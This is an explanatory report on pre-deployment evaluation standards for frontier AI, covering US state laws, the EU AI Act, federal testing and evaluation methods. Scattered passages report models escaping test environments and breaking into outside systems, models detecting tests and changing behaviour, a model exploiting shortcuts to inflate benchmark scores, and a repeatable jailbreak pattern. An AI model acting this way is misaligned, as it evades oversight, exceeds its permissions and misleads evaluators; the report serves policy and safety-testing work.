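# Pre-deployment interpretability and evaluation standards for frontier AI: what they could require and who could set them

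## What is a pre-deployment standard for frontier AI, and why do people want one?

A pre-deployment standard for frontier AI is a written specification of what a company must do or show before it releases a frontier model to the public. Frontier models are general-purpose AI systems at or near the highest capability of their time. Advocates of a standard worry that these models could help people commit serious crimes, or could act in ways their makers did not intend. Companies already test their models before release and publish some of the results. Advocates want those tests to meet requirements that the company does not set alone, and many also want a government to be able to stop a release that does not meet them.

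### From training run to release

Developers start building a frontier model with pretraining, in which they train a large neural network on a broad body of text and other data, usually to predict the next word or piece of a word. This can take several months, and developers commonly save copies of the model along the way, called checkpoints, to see how training is going. Further training then refines the model for particular tasks and lets it use more computing power while it works out an answer. Improvements increasingly come from this later stage, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the field by a team of more than 30 people led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Testing the model right after pretraining would therefore miss much of what the finished product can do.

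The developer next tests the model, and its own staff often start using it before any customer does. The developer can then release the model as a chat application, sell access to it through a programming interface, or publish its weights, the learned numbers that anyone can then copy and run. The model can gain new abilities even after release. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), an early and detailed proposal for regulating these models, describes how this can happen through fine-tuning the model on specialised data, telling it to reason step by step, or connecting it to tools such as a search engine.

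A developer can check a model at several points. Before training begins, it can try to predict the model's abilities from smaller versions. It can test checkpoints during training, then test the model before staff get access, before release, and before each large update. Anderljung and colleagues also suggested repeating a lighter assessment about every three months on models already in use. A pre-deployment standard in the usual sense focuses on the check before release, because the developer can still hold the model back then and may not be able to recall it later.

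Models can also cause harm during internal testing, which a release check does not cover. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* recounts that in July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### Testing a model and looking inside it

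An evaluation is a structured test. To learn whether a model could help someone break into computers, an evaluator can give it a real program's code and the tools to run that code, then ask it to find security flaws. Experts then check whether the reported flaws are real and whether an attacker could use them. For example, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a policy page from June 2026, reports that the company's Claude Mythos Preview model found thousands of high-severity flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser.

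A success like that shows that the model has the ability, but a failure is much weaker evidence that it doesn't, since it might have succeeded with better prompts, better tools or more attempts. Researchers use the term "elicitation" for the effort to bring out a model's full ability, and a low score after weak elicitation is poor evidence of safety.

Interpretability is the study of the computation inside a model. As a model processes a prompt, it produces a long series of internal numbers, called activations. A researcher can record these activations on two sets of prompts, one from safety tests and one from ordinary use, and train a small classifier, called a probe, to tell the two apart. The researcher can then run the probe during a new safety test. If the probe detects the "test" pattern, the model's good behaviour in that session is weaker evidence of how it will behave with customers.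 But the probe may be detecting only the formatting of test prompts, so the researcher needs to check its results too.

The example matters because it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The press release in AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) adds that some can alter their behaviour accordingly. Anderljung and colleagues argued in 2023 that assessments should extend to the internal causes of behaviour. To illustrate, they described a model that internally represents a user's beliefs and adjusts what it claims is true to match.

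### What a standard is, and its four parts

In *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence*, Miles Brundage describes a standard as a detailed and mutually agreed account of what counts as "safe and secure enough". This is broader than a technical standard in engineering, which a formal standards organisation writes and publishes. In his view, governance needs standards, incentives to follow them, and evidence that companies do.

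A pre-deployment standard is easy to confuse with a law or a safety framework. A law can make a standard enforceable. In the EU, the AI Act provides the fines, and a separate Code of Practice sets out much of the detail. A safety framework is a company's own document on how it assesses severe risks and what it will do at each level of risk. The company usually also decides whether it has met the framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a version of Anthropic's framework under which the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" make the final decision and then share it with the board.

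*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines an audit as rigorous third-party evaluation of a developer's systems and practices against relevant standards, together with verification of the developer's claims, both based on deep access to non-public information. An audit therefore needs a standard. A licence is permission that a developer would have to get from a government before acting, much as a drug company needs approval before it sells a medicine.

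A standard has four parts: the models it covers, the evidence it demands, the people who judge that evidence, and the consequences of failure. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal unveiled in autumn 2025, has all four. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the bill would cover any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Developers would have to supply code, training data and model weights on request for standardised and sometimes classified tests run by the Department of Energy. They could not release a model without complying, and violators would face steep daily fines.

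A proposal can be strict in one part and loose in another. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised a plan that would make developers wait for an evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, before every frontier release. Under that plan, CAISI could not block a release, and developers could go ahead if CAISI missed a deadline. Evaluations would therefore be finished before release only if CAISI had enough staff and tools to meet the deadline.

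### The dangers that proposals name

Four risks recur in the recent proposals, and Anthropic's framework lists them all:

- **Biological weapons.** The skills that speed up drug discovery could also make it cheaper and easier to develop a dangerous virus.
- **Cyberattack.** A model that finds software flaws for a hospital's defenders can find them for its attackers.
- **Loss of control.** An AI system may act outside its developer's control, and more capable systems could become much harder to rein in.
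- **Automated AI research.** Models that do the work of building better models could amplify the other three risks.

The list has changed. In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues named biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, evasion of human control, and highly persuasive, individually tailored disinformation. Automated research has since replaced disinformation, though not everywhere. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress in October 2026 would let the government block a model over biological weapons, cyberattacks or the model's evasion of its developer's controls, but not over automated research.

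### From the 2023 proposal to the 2026 calls for binding tests

The paper by Anderljung and colleagues had two dozen authors from universities, think tanks and companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Its argument is based on three problems. First, dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, and nobody can test for everything a general-purpose model might do. Second, safeguards on a released model can fail because users keep finding ways around them. Third, models spread. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMa model to researchers who applied, and within a week users had posted them on several public websites.

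*Frontier AI Regulation* therefore proposed a regime with three parts. Experts, companies and civil society would develop safety standards together. Disclosure rules, audits and whistleblower protection would help regulators see how frontier models are developed. Compliance mechanisms would range from voluntary certification to fines to a licence for releasing a model, and perhaps for developing one. According to the paper, self-regulation was unlikely to be enough, but licensing the models of 2023 might burden developers out of proportion to the risk. It therefore reserved licensing for when models could threaten public safety on a large scale.

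Their initial standards asked developers to assess dangerous capabilities and controllability, to let outside experts scrutinise the model, to tie the release decision to the assessed risk, and to keep monitoring afterwards. The rule for release had four outcomes:

| Result of the assessment | What the developer should do |
|---|---|
| Severe risk is extremely unlikely | Release with no extra restrictions |
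| No severe risk found, but notable uncertainty | Limit who can obtain the weights and monitor closely, for example for 12 months |
| Some uses are dangerous, others safe | Release with strong safeguards, such as identity checks on users or bans on certain applications |
| Severe risk that safeguards cannot reliably reduce | Do not release; secure the model against theft and consider deleting it |

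The paper proposed regulating models that could be dangerous, but it had no rigorous way to tell in advance which planned models those would be. As a simple substitute, it suggested a threshold of training compute, such as 10²⁶ operations, while acknowledging that better algorithms would make the threshold steadily less reliable.

For the next two years US policy stayed mostly voluntary. Companies published safety frameworks, and the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024) pointed developers to government guidelines on preventing misuse. Dario Amodei's essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published alongside Anthropic's framework in June 2026, explains why the company did not press for more at the time. Anthropic expected serious risks but could not tell what form they would take, and feared that an early law would create pointless paperwork while missing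 the real dangers. It backed transparency laws instead, and California, New York and Illinois have since passed them.

In the same essay, Amodei argues that this period is over. He cites Mythos Preview as proof that the risks have arrived, and proposes rules modelled on aviation, with mandatory third-party testing in the four risk areas and a government power to block or reverse a release. In July a bipartisan House group introduced the Frontier Act. It would license independent organisations to assess AI companies and let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict development that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

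The US government adopted a milder measure that autumn. In September, President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which creates no new legal duty (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The signatories agreed to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, but according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord specifies no single testing method and no common, government-appointed auditor.

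Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that by late November Amodei was asking for still more, including checks earlier in a model's life, with risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally. Some politicians think even this is too weak, including Representative Greg Casar, who wants a ban on AI "too powerful for humans to control". Trump, by contrast, has called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax".

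### The case for a standard, and the main doubt

Advocates point to a conflict of interest, since the company that judges whether a model is safe enough to sell also profits from selling it and faces pressure from rivals. Amodei, who runs such a company, concedes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom. Brundage adds that suspicion makes the race worse, because a developer that doubts its competitors' safety claims has a reason to cut corners itself. A shared standard with outside checking would ease both problems.

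The reason to check a model before release is that release can be irreversible. Fines and lawsuits work reasonably well when a company can withdraw a faulty product, but a developer cannot withdraw model weights that have been published or stolen. Running a model also costs far less than creating one, so many more people could misuse a dangerous model than could have built it. The argument is weaker for a model that customers can use only through the company's servers, because the company can restrict or shut off access, though this doesn't undo harm already done.

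A newer argument, which appeals to people who distrust regulation, is that if governments are going to stop releases anyway, with written criteria developers at least know what they have to show. In August 2026 the advocacy group ARI (2026) wrote that the Trump administration was regularly preventing frontier releases on unspecified criteria, and in June the US government had forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. LawAI, a legal think tank, objects that officials were relying on powers never designed for AI and gave the company no due process.

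The main doubt is that the science may be too young to standardise. Anderljung and colleagues warned that premature rules could lock in poor methods and entrench the largest companies, which can best afford to comply. The second risk is a reason for some caution when a leading developer drafts the law. More recently, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that reliable pre-deployment testing has become harder, and interpretability methods remain limited.

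According to the same report, several companies released new models with additional safeguards in 2025 after their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing weapons. The companies were able to decide what precautions to take even though the tests were inconclusive. The immaturity of the science is therefore a much stronger objection to a standard that relies on a precise pass mark, or on reading a model's intentions from its activations, than to one that requires developers to run the tests, let outsiders check them, and take set precautions when the results are unclear.

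## What must developers already do before release?

As of December 2026, neither the United States nor the European Union requires a frontier model to pass a set test before release. California requires developers to disclose how they assess severe risks and what they found, and New York and Illinois are about to do the same. Under the EU AI Act, developers must also reduce the risks they find, and a regulator can restrict a model if they don't. The US federal government relies on voluntary arrangements, although it has used export controls to force two models offline.

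| Rule | Binding or voluntary | Tests required | Outside assessment required | Interpretability mentioned | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Binding | Risk assessments that the developer designs | No, but a large developer must disclose how far it used outsiders | No | No |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Binding | As in California | As in California | No | No, but large developers must register |
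| Illinois's SB 315 (registration from 2027, audits from 2028) | Binding | As in California | Yes, a yearly audit of compliance | No | No, but large developers must register |
| EU AI Act, for models with systemic risk | Act binding, Code of Practice voluntary | Yes, but with no pass mark | Yes, as the Commission reads the Act | Not in the Commission's list of filings | Yes, the AI Office can restrict a model |
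| CAISI agreements (May 2026) | Voluntary | CAISI's own, with no published pass mark | CAISI does the testing | Not in the announcement | No |
| Executive order (June 2026) | Voluntary for developers | A classified cyber benchmark | Optional government access | No | No |
| Federal framework (August 2026) | Officially voluntary | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished | None under the order |
| White House Accord (September 2026) | Voluntary | Monitoring, with no set tests | Yes, by an auditor or evaluator | Not in press accounts of the text | No |

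Interpretability is almost absent from these rules. The word does not appear in any of the three state laws or in the executive order. The European Commission asks developers to file four kinds of document: notifications, incident reports, safety frameworks and reports on each model. A developer can therefore meet every state requirement without examining the inside of its model, though it can include interpretability results in the reports it must publish.

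### Three state laws with much the same text

*California SB 53* (2025) is the oldest of the three laws. New York's governor signed the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The amendment moved it closer to California's law (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*), and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois followed in July 2026 with the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, better known as SB 315. Long passages of the three laws are identical.

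All three apply to developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, including later fine-tuning. Most of the duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", meaning one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year.

The laws deal with catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft, or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition therefore seems to exclude a cyberattack in which a human hacker stays in charge and uses a model as a tool, even though cyberattacks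 by people are one of the main dangers that advocates of standards cite.

A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which the company considers a capability dangerous, the safeguards it then applies, its use of outside assessors, and the risks of using the model internally. The company decides what to say on each. The laws do not specify where to set the thresholds, which tests to run, or how well the safeguards must work.

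Developers must also publish a transparency report with each new frontier model. Smaller developers need only give basic facts such as the release date and the intended uses. Large ones must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. A system card with this information is enough, so companies that already publish detailed system cards have little new to write. Developers may publish the report on the day of release, so nobody outside the company has to see the results in time to object.

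Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, by default every three months. These summaries stay confidential.

The laws contain one indirect way to hold back a model, because a large developer that breaks its own framework also breaks the law. If a company's framework promises that outside biologists will test every model before release, releasing one without that test could cost the company up to $1 million. But the company can rewrite its framework. It has 30 days after a material change to publish the new version and its reasons, so on a literal reading it could loosen the framework, release the model and publish both afterwards. Penalizing companies for breaking their frameworks also gives their lawyers a reason to prefer vague commitments, which are harder to break.

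Developers must report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days of discovery in California, and within 72 hours in New York and Illinois. All three states require a report within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The narrow definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control or tampering with a model's weights that leads to death or injury, and a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. If an AI agent breaks into another company's servers during a test, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face in July, and nobody is hurt, the developer probably has to report it only if the damage is enormous or the agent deceived its developer in this way.

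The maximum penalty in California is $1 million per violation, while New York and Illinois allow up to $3 million for later violations. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large, and it is trivial for the leading developers. The threat of a public lawsuit by the attorney general may matter more to them. The same penalties apply to materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith, so misreporting test results is now a legal risk. California and Illinois also protect employees who report dangers or violations. Without such reports, outsiders would be unlikely to learn that a company had ignored its framework.

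New York and Illinois also require large developers to register. From January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state without a current disclosure statement. The statement gives the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the listed contents include nothing about the model. The rule resembles a licensing requirement, but the developer can go ahead once it files the statement and pays a share of the regulator's costs. A company that doesn't file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day. New York's regulator, an office within the state's Department of Financial Services, can also add reporting requirements through its own rules, so the demands on developers there could grow without a new law.

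Illinois is the only one of the three to require an audit, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) points out. From 1 January 2028, every large developer must hire an independent auditor once a year. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor can see all reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published, but the developer may require the auditor to review them on its premises and may restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

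The auditor has to judge whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's rules on frameworks and disclosure, not whether a model is safe. A company that faithfully follows a weak framework would likely get a clean report. The audit is annual and not tied to any release, so a developer could release a model and replace it before the next audit.

### The EU AI Act and its voluntary Code

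The EU AI Act requires developers to reduce the risks of their most advanced general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", whereas the state laws leave that to the company's framework. The Act presumes a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the state laws' threshold, though the European Commission is reviewing the EU threshold.

The developers of these models must address cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear disasters, as well as the manipulation of people and threats to their fundamental rights, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* summarises Article 55 of the Act as requiring them to assess and reduce risks, document their safety tests and report serious incidents.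 The European Commission's *General FAQ* adds that they must notify the Commission when they are developing such a model.

These rules don't set a pass mark. The developer carries out the assessment, and no official has to approve the model before it goes on sale. But if the developer does the assessment badly, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can demand documents, evaluate the model itself, order corrections and impose fines. It can also restrict the model's access to the EU market, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with an annual turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million, a far stronger incentive than any of the state penalties.

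The Code of Practice covers matters such as how to run evaluations. The European Commission presents it as a way to demonstrate compliance, but it isn't law. According to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed it. Elon Musk's company signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta has not signed. Meta still has the same legal duties as its rivals, but it has to show in some other way that it meets them.

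The requirement for outside testing is less settled. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for tech sovereignty, told journalists in November that the Act obliges the maker of a very capable model to have external experts test it, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Her statement shows how the Commission intends to apply the Act, but a company could still dispute how much outside testing it must arrange.

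The duties on developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine them since 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those employers use in recruitment, to December 2027 and August 2028, but the duties on general-purpose models still apply (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026).

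The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. One asked developers about safety, security, independent external evaluations and monitoring after release, and the other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. If the answers are insufficient, the Office can evaluate a model itself.

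The Office then turned to the summer's accidents, which included OpenAI's intrusion at Hugging Face and three incidents disclosed by Anthropic. In those three, Claude got into outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, after a testing partner mistakenly left it with real internet access. The Commission questioned both companies in October and again on 6 November, and received their answers by 24 November. KultureGeek cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations should begin in December, or in January at the latest. So far the Commission has announced no investigation and fined neither company.

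The Act may not cover these cases, because it exempts some research and development that takes place before a product reaches the market, and the models escaped during internal tests. But Article 55 also covers risks from a model's development. Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, according to Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*. If that view prevails, the EU can already penalise a developer for what its model does before release. Otherwise, much of the danger from testing would fall outside the Act.

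Enforcement also depends on what the Office can find out. Virkkunen said the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, and that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. Agence Europe reports that 40 of the Office's 140 staff work on AI safety. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of several organisations that urged the Commission to use its new powers, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years.

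### Federal testing in the United States

CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests models under agreements with individual companies. In May 2026 it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated its earlier partnerships (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

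Developers frequently give CAISI versions of a model with safeguards reduced or removed. This lets testers measure what the model can do, since an ordinary version might refuse. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. But the announcement includes no score that a model must reach and no promise by the companies to wait for CAISI's findings.

President Trump created a second route on 2 June when he signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (Executive Office of the President, 2026). It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber capabilities and to design a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, a developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30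 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, which the government helps to choose. Earlier drafts of the order allowed 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, so the public may have to wait longer. A high score on the benchmark brings the model into the voluntary scheme but does not count as a failure, and the order does not specify what the government should do if it finds something alarming. The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, not biological weapons or loss of control. The order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or preclearance for new models.

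The agencies reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The thresholds are also classified, so outsiders can't tell which models the scheme covers or what a developer agrees to when it joins.

By August, the government had already shown that it could take a model off the market without any such scheme. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The ban included foreigners inside the United States, and Anthropic had to disable the models for everyone (Kahn, 2026). The department lifted the controls on 30 June, according to DW. OpenAI had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6, but at the government's request it began with a small group of partners.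 The administration cleared a broad launch in July.

The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, argues that these steps amount to a licensing system that is voluntary in name only. OpenAI's announcement supports part of this argument, since the company said it limited the launch because the government asked. The claim that OpenAI agreed because it had seen what happened to Anthropic is plausible, but the evidence for it is mostly the timing. The think tank accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and objects mainly to the secrecy and the lack of limits on the president's power. In practice, GPT-5.6 needed official approval for a broad launch, and the government has not published the criteria it applied.

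### The White House Accord

The newest commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. It is one page long and asks each company for four layers of control, which IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* describes:

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment. The controls cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
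2. **An internal oversight team.** This team checks that the controls and monitoring work, and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. **An outside auditor or evaluator.** An independent party assesses whether the safeguards are working.
4. **A board committee.** Independent directors oversee the process and receive reports from the internal and external reviewers.

The first layer applies during training, earlier than the transparency reports that the state laws require at release. The third also requires more than Illinois will, because an auditor under the Accord would assess whether the safeguards work, while an auditor in Illinois will assess whether the company has followed the law and its own framework.

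The Accord has no legal force. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and that several technology leaders at the meeting did not sign, including Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. The signatories accept that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time. A company that wanted to bind itself sooner could write the outside audit into its safety framework, and California could then fine it for skipping the audit.

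## What could an evaluation standard require?

An evaluation standard would specify how to test a model so that people outside the testing team can rely on the result. The state laws and the White House Accord don't do this, but four non-binding documents contain much of what such a standard would need. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's Code of Practice, has an appendix on evaluations. In the United States, CAISI (since renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence) released draft guidance on automated benchmarks, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a checklist for reporting chemical and biological tests. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026)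 covers tests by outside assessors.

### Stating the threat

An assessor first has to specify who might misuse the model and what they might do with it. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of a small group trying to make a dangerous pathogen with about $15,000 and no training beyond an undergraduate science degree. If a lack of laboratory skill usually stops such people, the assessor should test whether the model can give expert help when an experiment goes wrong. A general biology exam would be a poor substitute, because a model could pass it and still be of little use in a laboratory.

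STREAM asks the company to name the type of attacker, the route to harm and the capability it is concerned about, so readers can judge whether the test fits the threat. The Code requires signatories to write scenarios for each serious risk they identify, but specifies only an "appropriate" number in "appropriate" detail. A regulator can easily check that a scenario exists, but needs a biosecurity or hacking expert to judge whether it is the right one.

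### Testing ability, tendency and safeguards

A capability test measures what a model can do. A propensity test measures what it tends to do, such as whether an agent hides its mistakes from the user. A safeguard test measures how well refusals, filters and monitoring hold up against someone trying to get past them.

Capability and safeguard tests need different versions of the model. Assessors should measure capability on a version with as few safeguards as possible, as CAISI often does. Safeguard tests need a determined attacker working on the version that customers will get. OpenAI reports that experts at the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found a single attack pattern that got GPT-5.5 to produce forbidden cyber content across the malicious requests they tried. They then used a coding agent to build software that applied the pattern automatically. A tester who only typed hostile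 questions by hand could have missed how easy the attack was to repeat.

The Code covers all three kinds of test and adds open-ended testing to look for surprises. The more a release decision depends on safeguards, the more thoroughly the company must test them. For example, a company that considers its model safe only because a filter blocks dangerous biology questions has to test that filter thoroughly.

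Propensity tests have the least written guidance, although they matter most for loss of control. OpenAI's playbook leaves them unresolved, and the NIST draft concentrates on capabilities. In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten governments including the EU, published a guide to automated tests. *Best Practice* (2026), as the guide is called, excludes propensity tests. The Code requires them but doesn't explain how to design one that works when the model may recognise that it is being tested.

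### Fixing the set-up

A model's score depends heavily on the harness, OpenAI's term for the software that gives the model tools, keeps track of its work and lets it retry failed steps. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on long hacking tasks when the harness condensed earlier work so that the important details stayed available. The score also depends on how many tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) the model is allowed to use. When UK AISI raised the limit in its simulated network attacks from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest limit, so such a score is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

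A useful report therefore has to state the exact model version, its active safeguards, its tools and its budget. STREAM and the playbook call for most of this. The Code also requires testers to elicit a model's capabilities at least as well as the relevant attackers could. This requirement is fairly easy to apply when the attackers are criminals using public tools, but much harder when they are a foreign intelligence service whose methods the assessor doesn't know.

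The number of attempts a model gets at a task can greatly change its result. Suppose a model solves a task in 20% of attempts. If the assessor gives it ten attempts and counts the task as solved when any of them succeeds, its chance of success is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. The 89% figure is a better estimate of how often an attacker who can keep trying will succeed, while the 20% figure is more relevant to a customer who needs the job done the first time. A standard has to specify both the number of attempts and how to score them.

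Assessors also need to improve their prompts without tailoring them to the final questions, because tailoring would inflate the score. The International Network suggests setting aside two to five questions for first experiments, using 70–80% of the rest to refine the method, and keeping the remainder unseen until the final run. It treats this split as a rule of thumb, since a large test needs a smaller proportion for tuning.

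Evaluation takes skilled people and time. The European Commission's Code gives examples of qualifications for testers, including a relevant PhD, three years of work in the field, or having designed a well-known test for the risk. It also requires adequate computing power and engineering support. It gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of enough time for most risks and methods. A company that allowed ten days would not automatically break the Code, but it should expect to explain why ten were enough.

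### Comparing scores and checking them

A model's score of 55% is hard to interpret without knowing how people score on the same test. McCaslin and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which science undergraduates score 60% on multiple-choice questions about laboratory problems. A model that scores lower than the undergraduates probably lacks expert-level skill. STREAM asks companies to describe the people in the comparison, how they were recruited, and how the human test differed from the model's. A company without a human baseline has to explain why and offer another comparison.

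An earlier model can also serve as a baseline. Under the Code, a signatory can skip outside evaluation of a risk if its new model scores no higher than an already assessed model on relevant benchmarks, raises no materially different scenario, and has no known differences that would materially increase the risk. This saves a lot of repeated work on minor updates. It also makes the choice of benchmarks important, because a new ability that they don't measure could go unnoticed.

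NIST's draft calls for evaluators to report standard errors or confidence intervals, according to *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026). Scores vary because a model can answer the same question differently each time and because a different set of questions would have produced a different score. Repeating the test with the same questions reduces only the first kind of variation. In a separate publication, AI 800-3, NIST tested 22 models on three benchmarks and showed how a statistical model can separate the two kinds of variation and estimate each question's difficulty.

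Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that the draft should go further and make repeated runs a basic requirement. It draws on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models, and reports that reliability has improved only slightly while accuracy has risen steadily. Two models can have the same average score even if one always fails the same tasks and the other fails unpredictably. Requiring repeated runs makes sense for a company choosing a model to rely on. For misuse, however, an unreliable model can be nearly as dangerous as a reliable one if the attacker loses little by failing.

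Assessors also have to read what the model did, since it can earn a high score by cheating. The evaluation group METR estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they would take a person. OpenAI reports that METR's first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. Reviewers then found that some successes exploited shortcuts in the tests, and removing those lowered the estimate to about 6 hours. Errors that lower scores are also common, such as a missing file that makes a task impossible.

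The Code requires developers to send the AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples are enough to show what a test looks like, but too few to find most problems. If the model cheated in a tenth of its runs, five samples would include no cheating 59% of the time (0.9⁵). The Office can ask for more, and probably should whenever a release depends on one test.

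### Connecting the result to a decision

A company should say before the test what each result would mean, or it can explain away a bad score. STREAM asks for the scores that would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability, and whether the company chose them in advance. In the laboratory example, a score below 60% is strong evidence that the model lacks the skill. A higher score is only weak evidence that the model has it, because answering multiple-choice questions is much easier than helping with a real experiment. The company would then need a harder test. STREAM also asks how long staff had to interpret the results before release, which could reveal that a company tested its model too late to act on them.

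Under the European Commission's Code, a signatory defines measurable levels of risk, based mainly on capabilities, and decides which are acceptable. It has to leave a safety margin for weak elicitation and for safeguards that may fail, and it may go ahead only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable. Because each signatory chooses its own levels and margin, two companies could get the same results and reach opposite decisions.

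The AI Office receives the full report by the day of release. If the Office thinks the company is acting in good faith, the company can send the full report up to 15 business days later, as long as it promptly sends an interim version with its reasons for releasing the model. Customers may therefore use a model for three weeks before the Office sees the detailed test results.

| Document | What an outsider can check | What remains a matter of judgement |
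|---|---|---|
| EU Code, evaluation appendix | Whether testers had time, resources and a version with few safeguards, and whether the developer tested its safeguards | Whether the methods were "state of the art" and the remaining risk is acceptable |
| OpenAI's playbook | Whether the report states its claim, set-up, budget and checks for cheating | Which harness is good enough, and when to stop trying to improve it |
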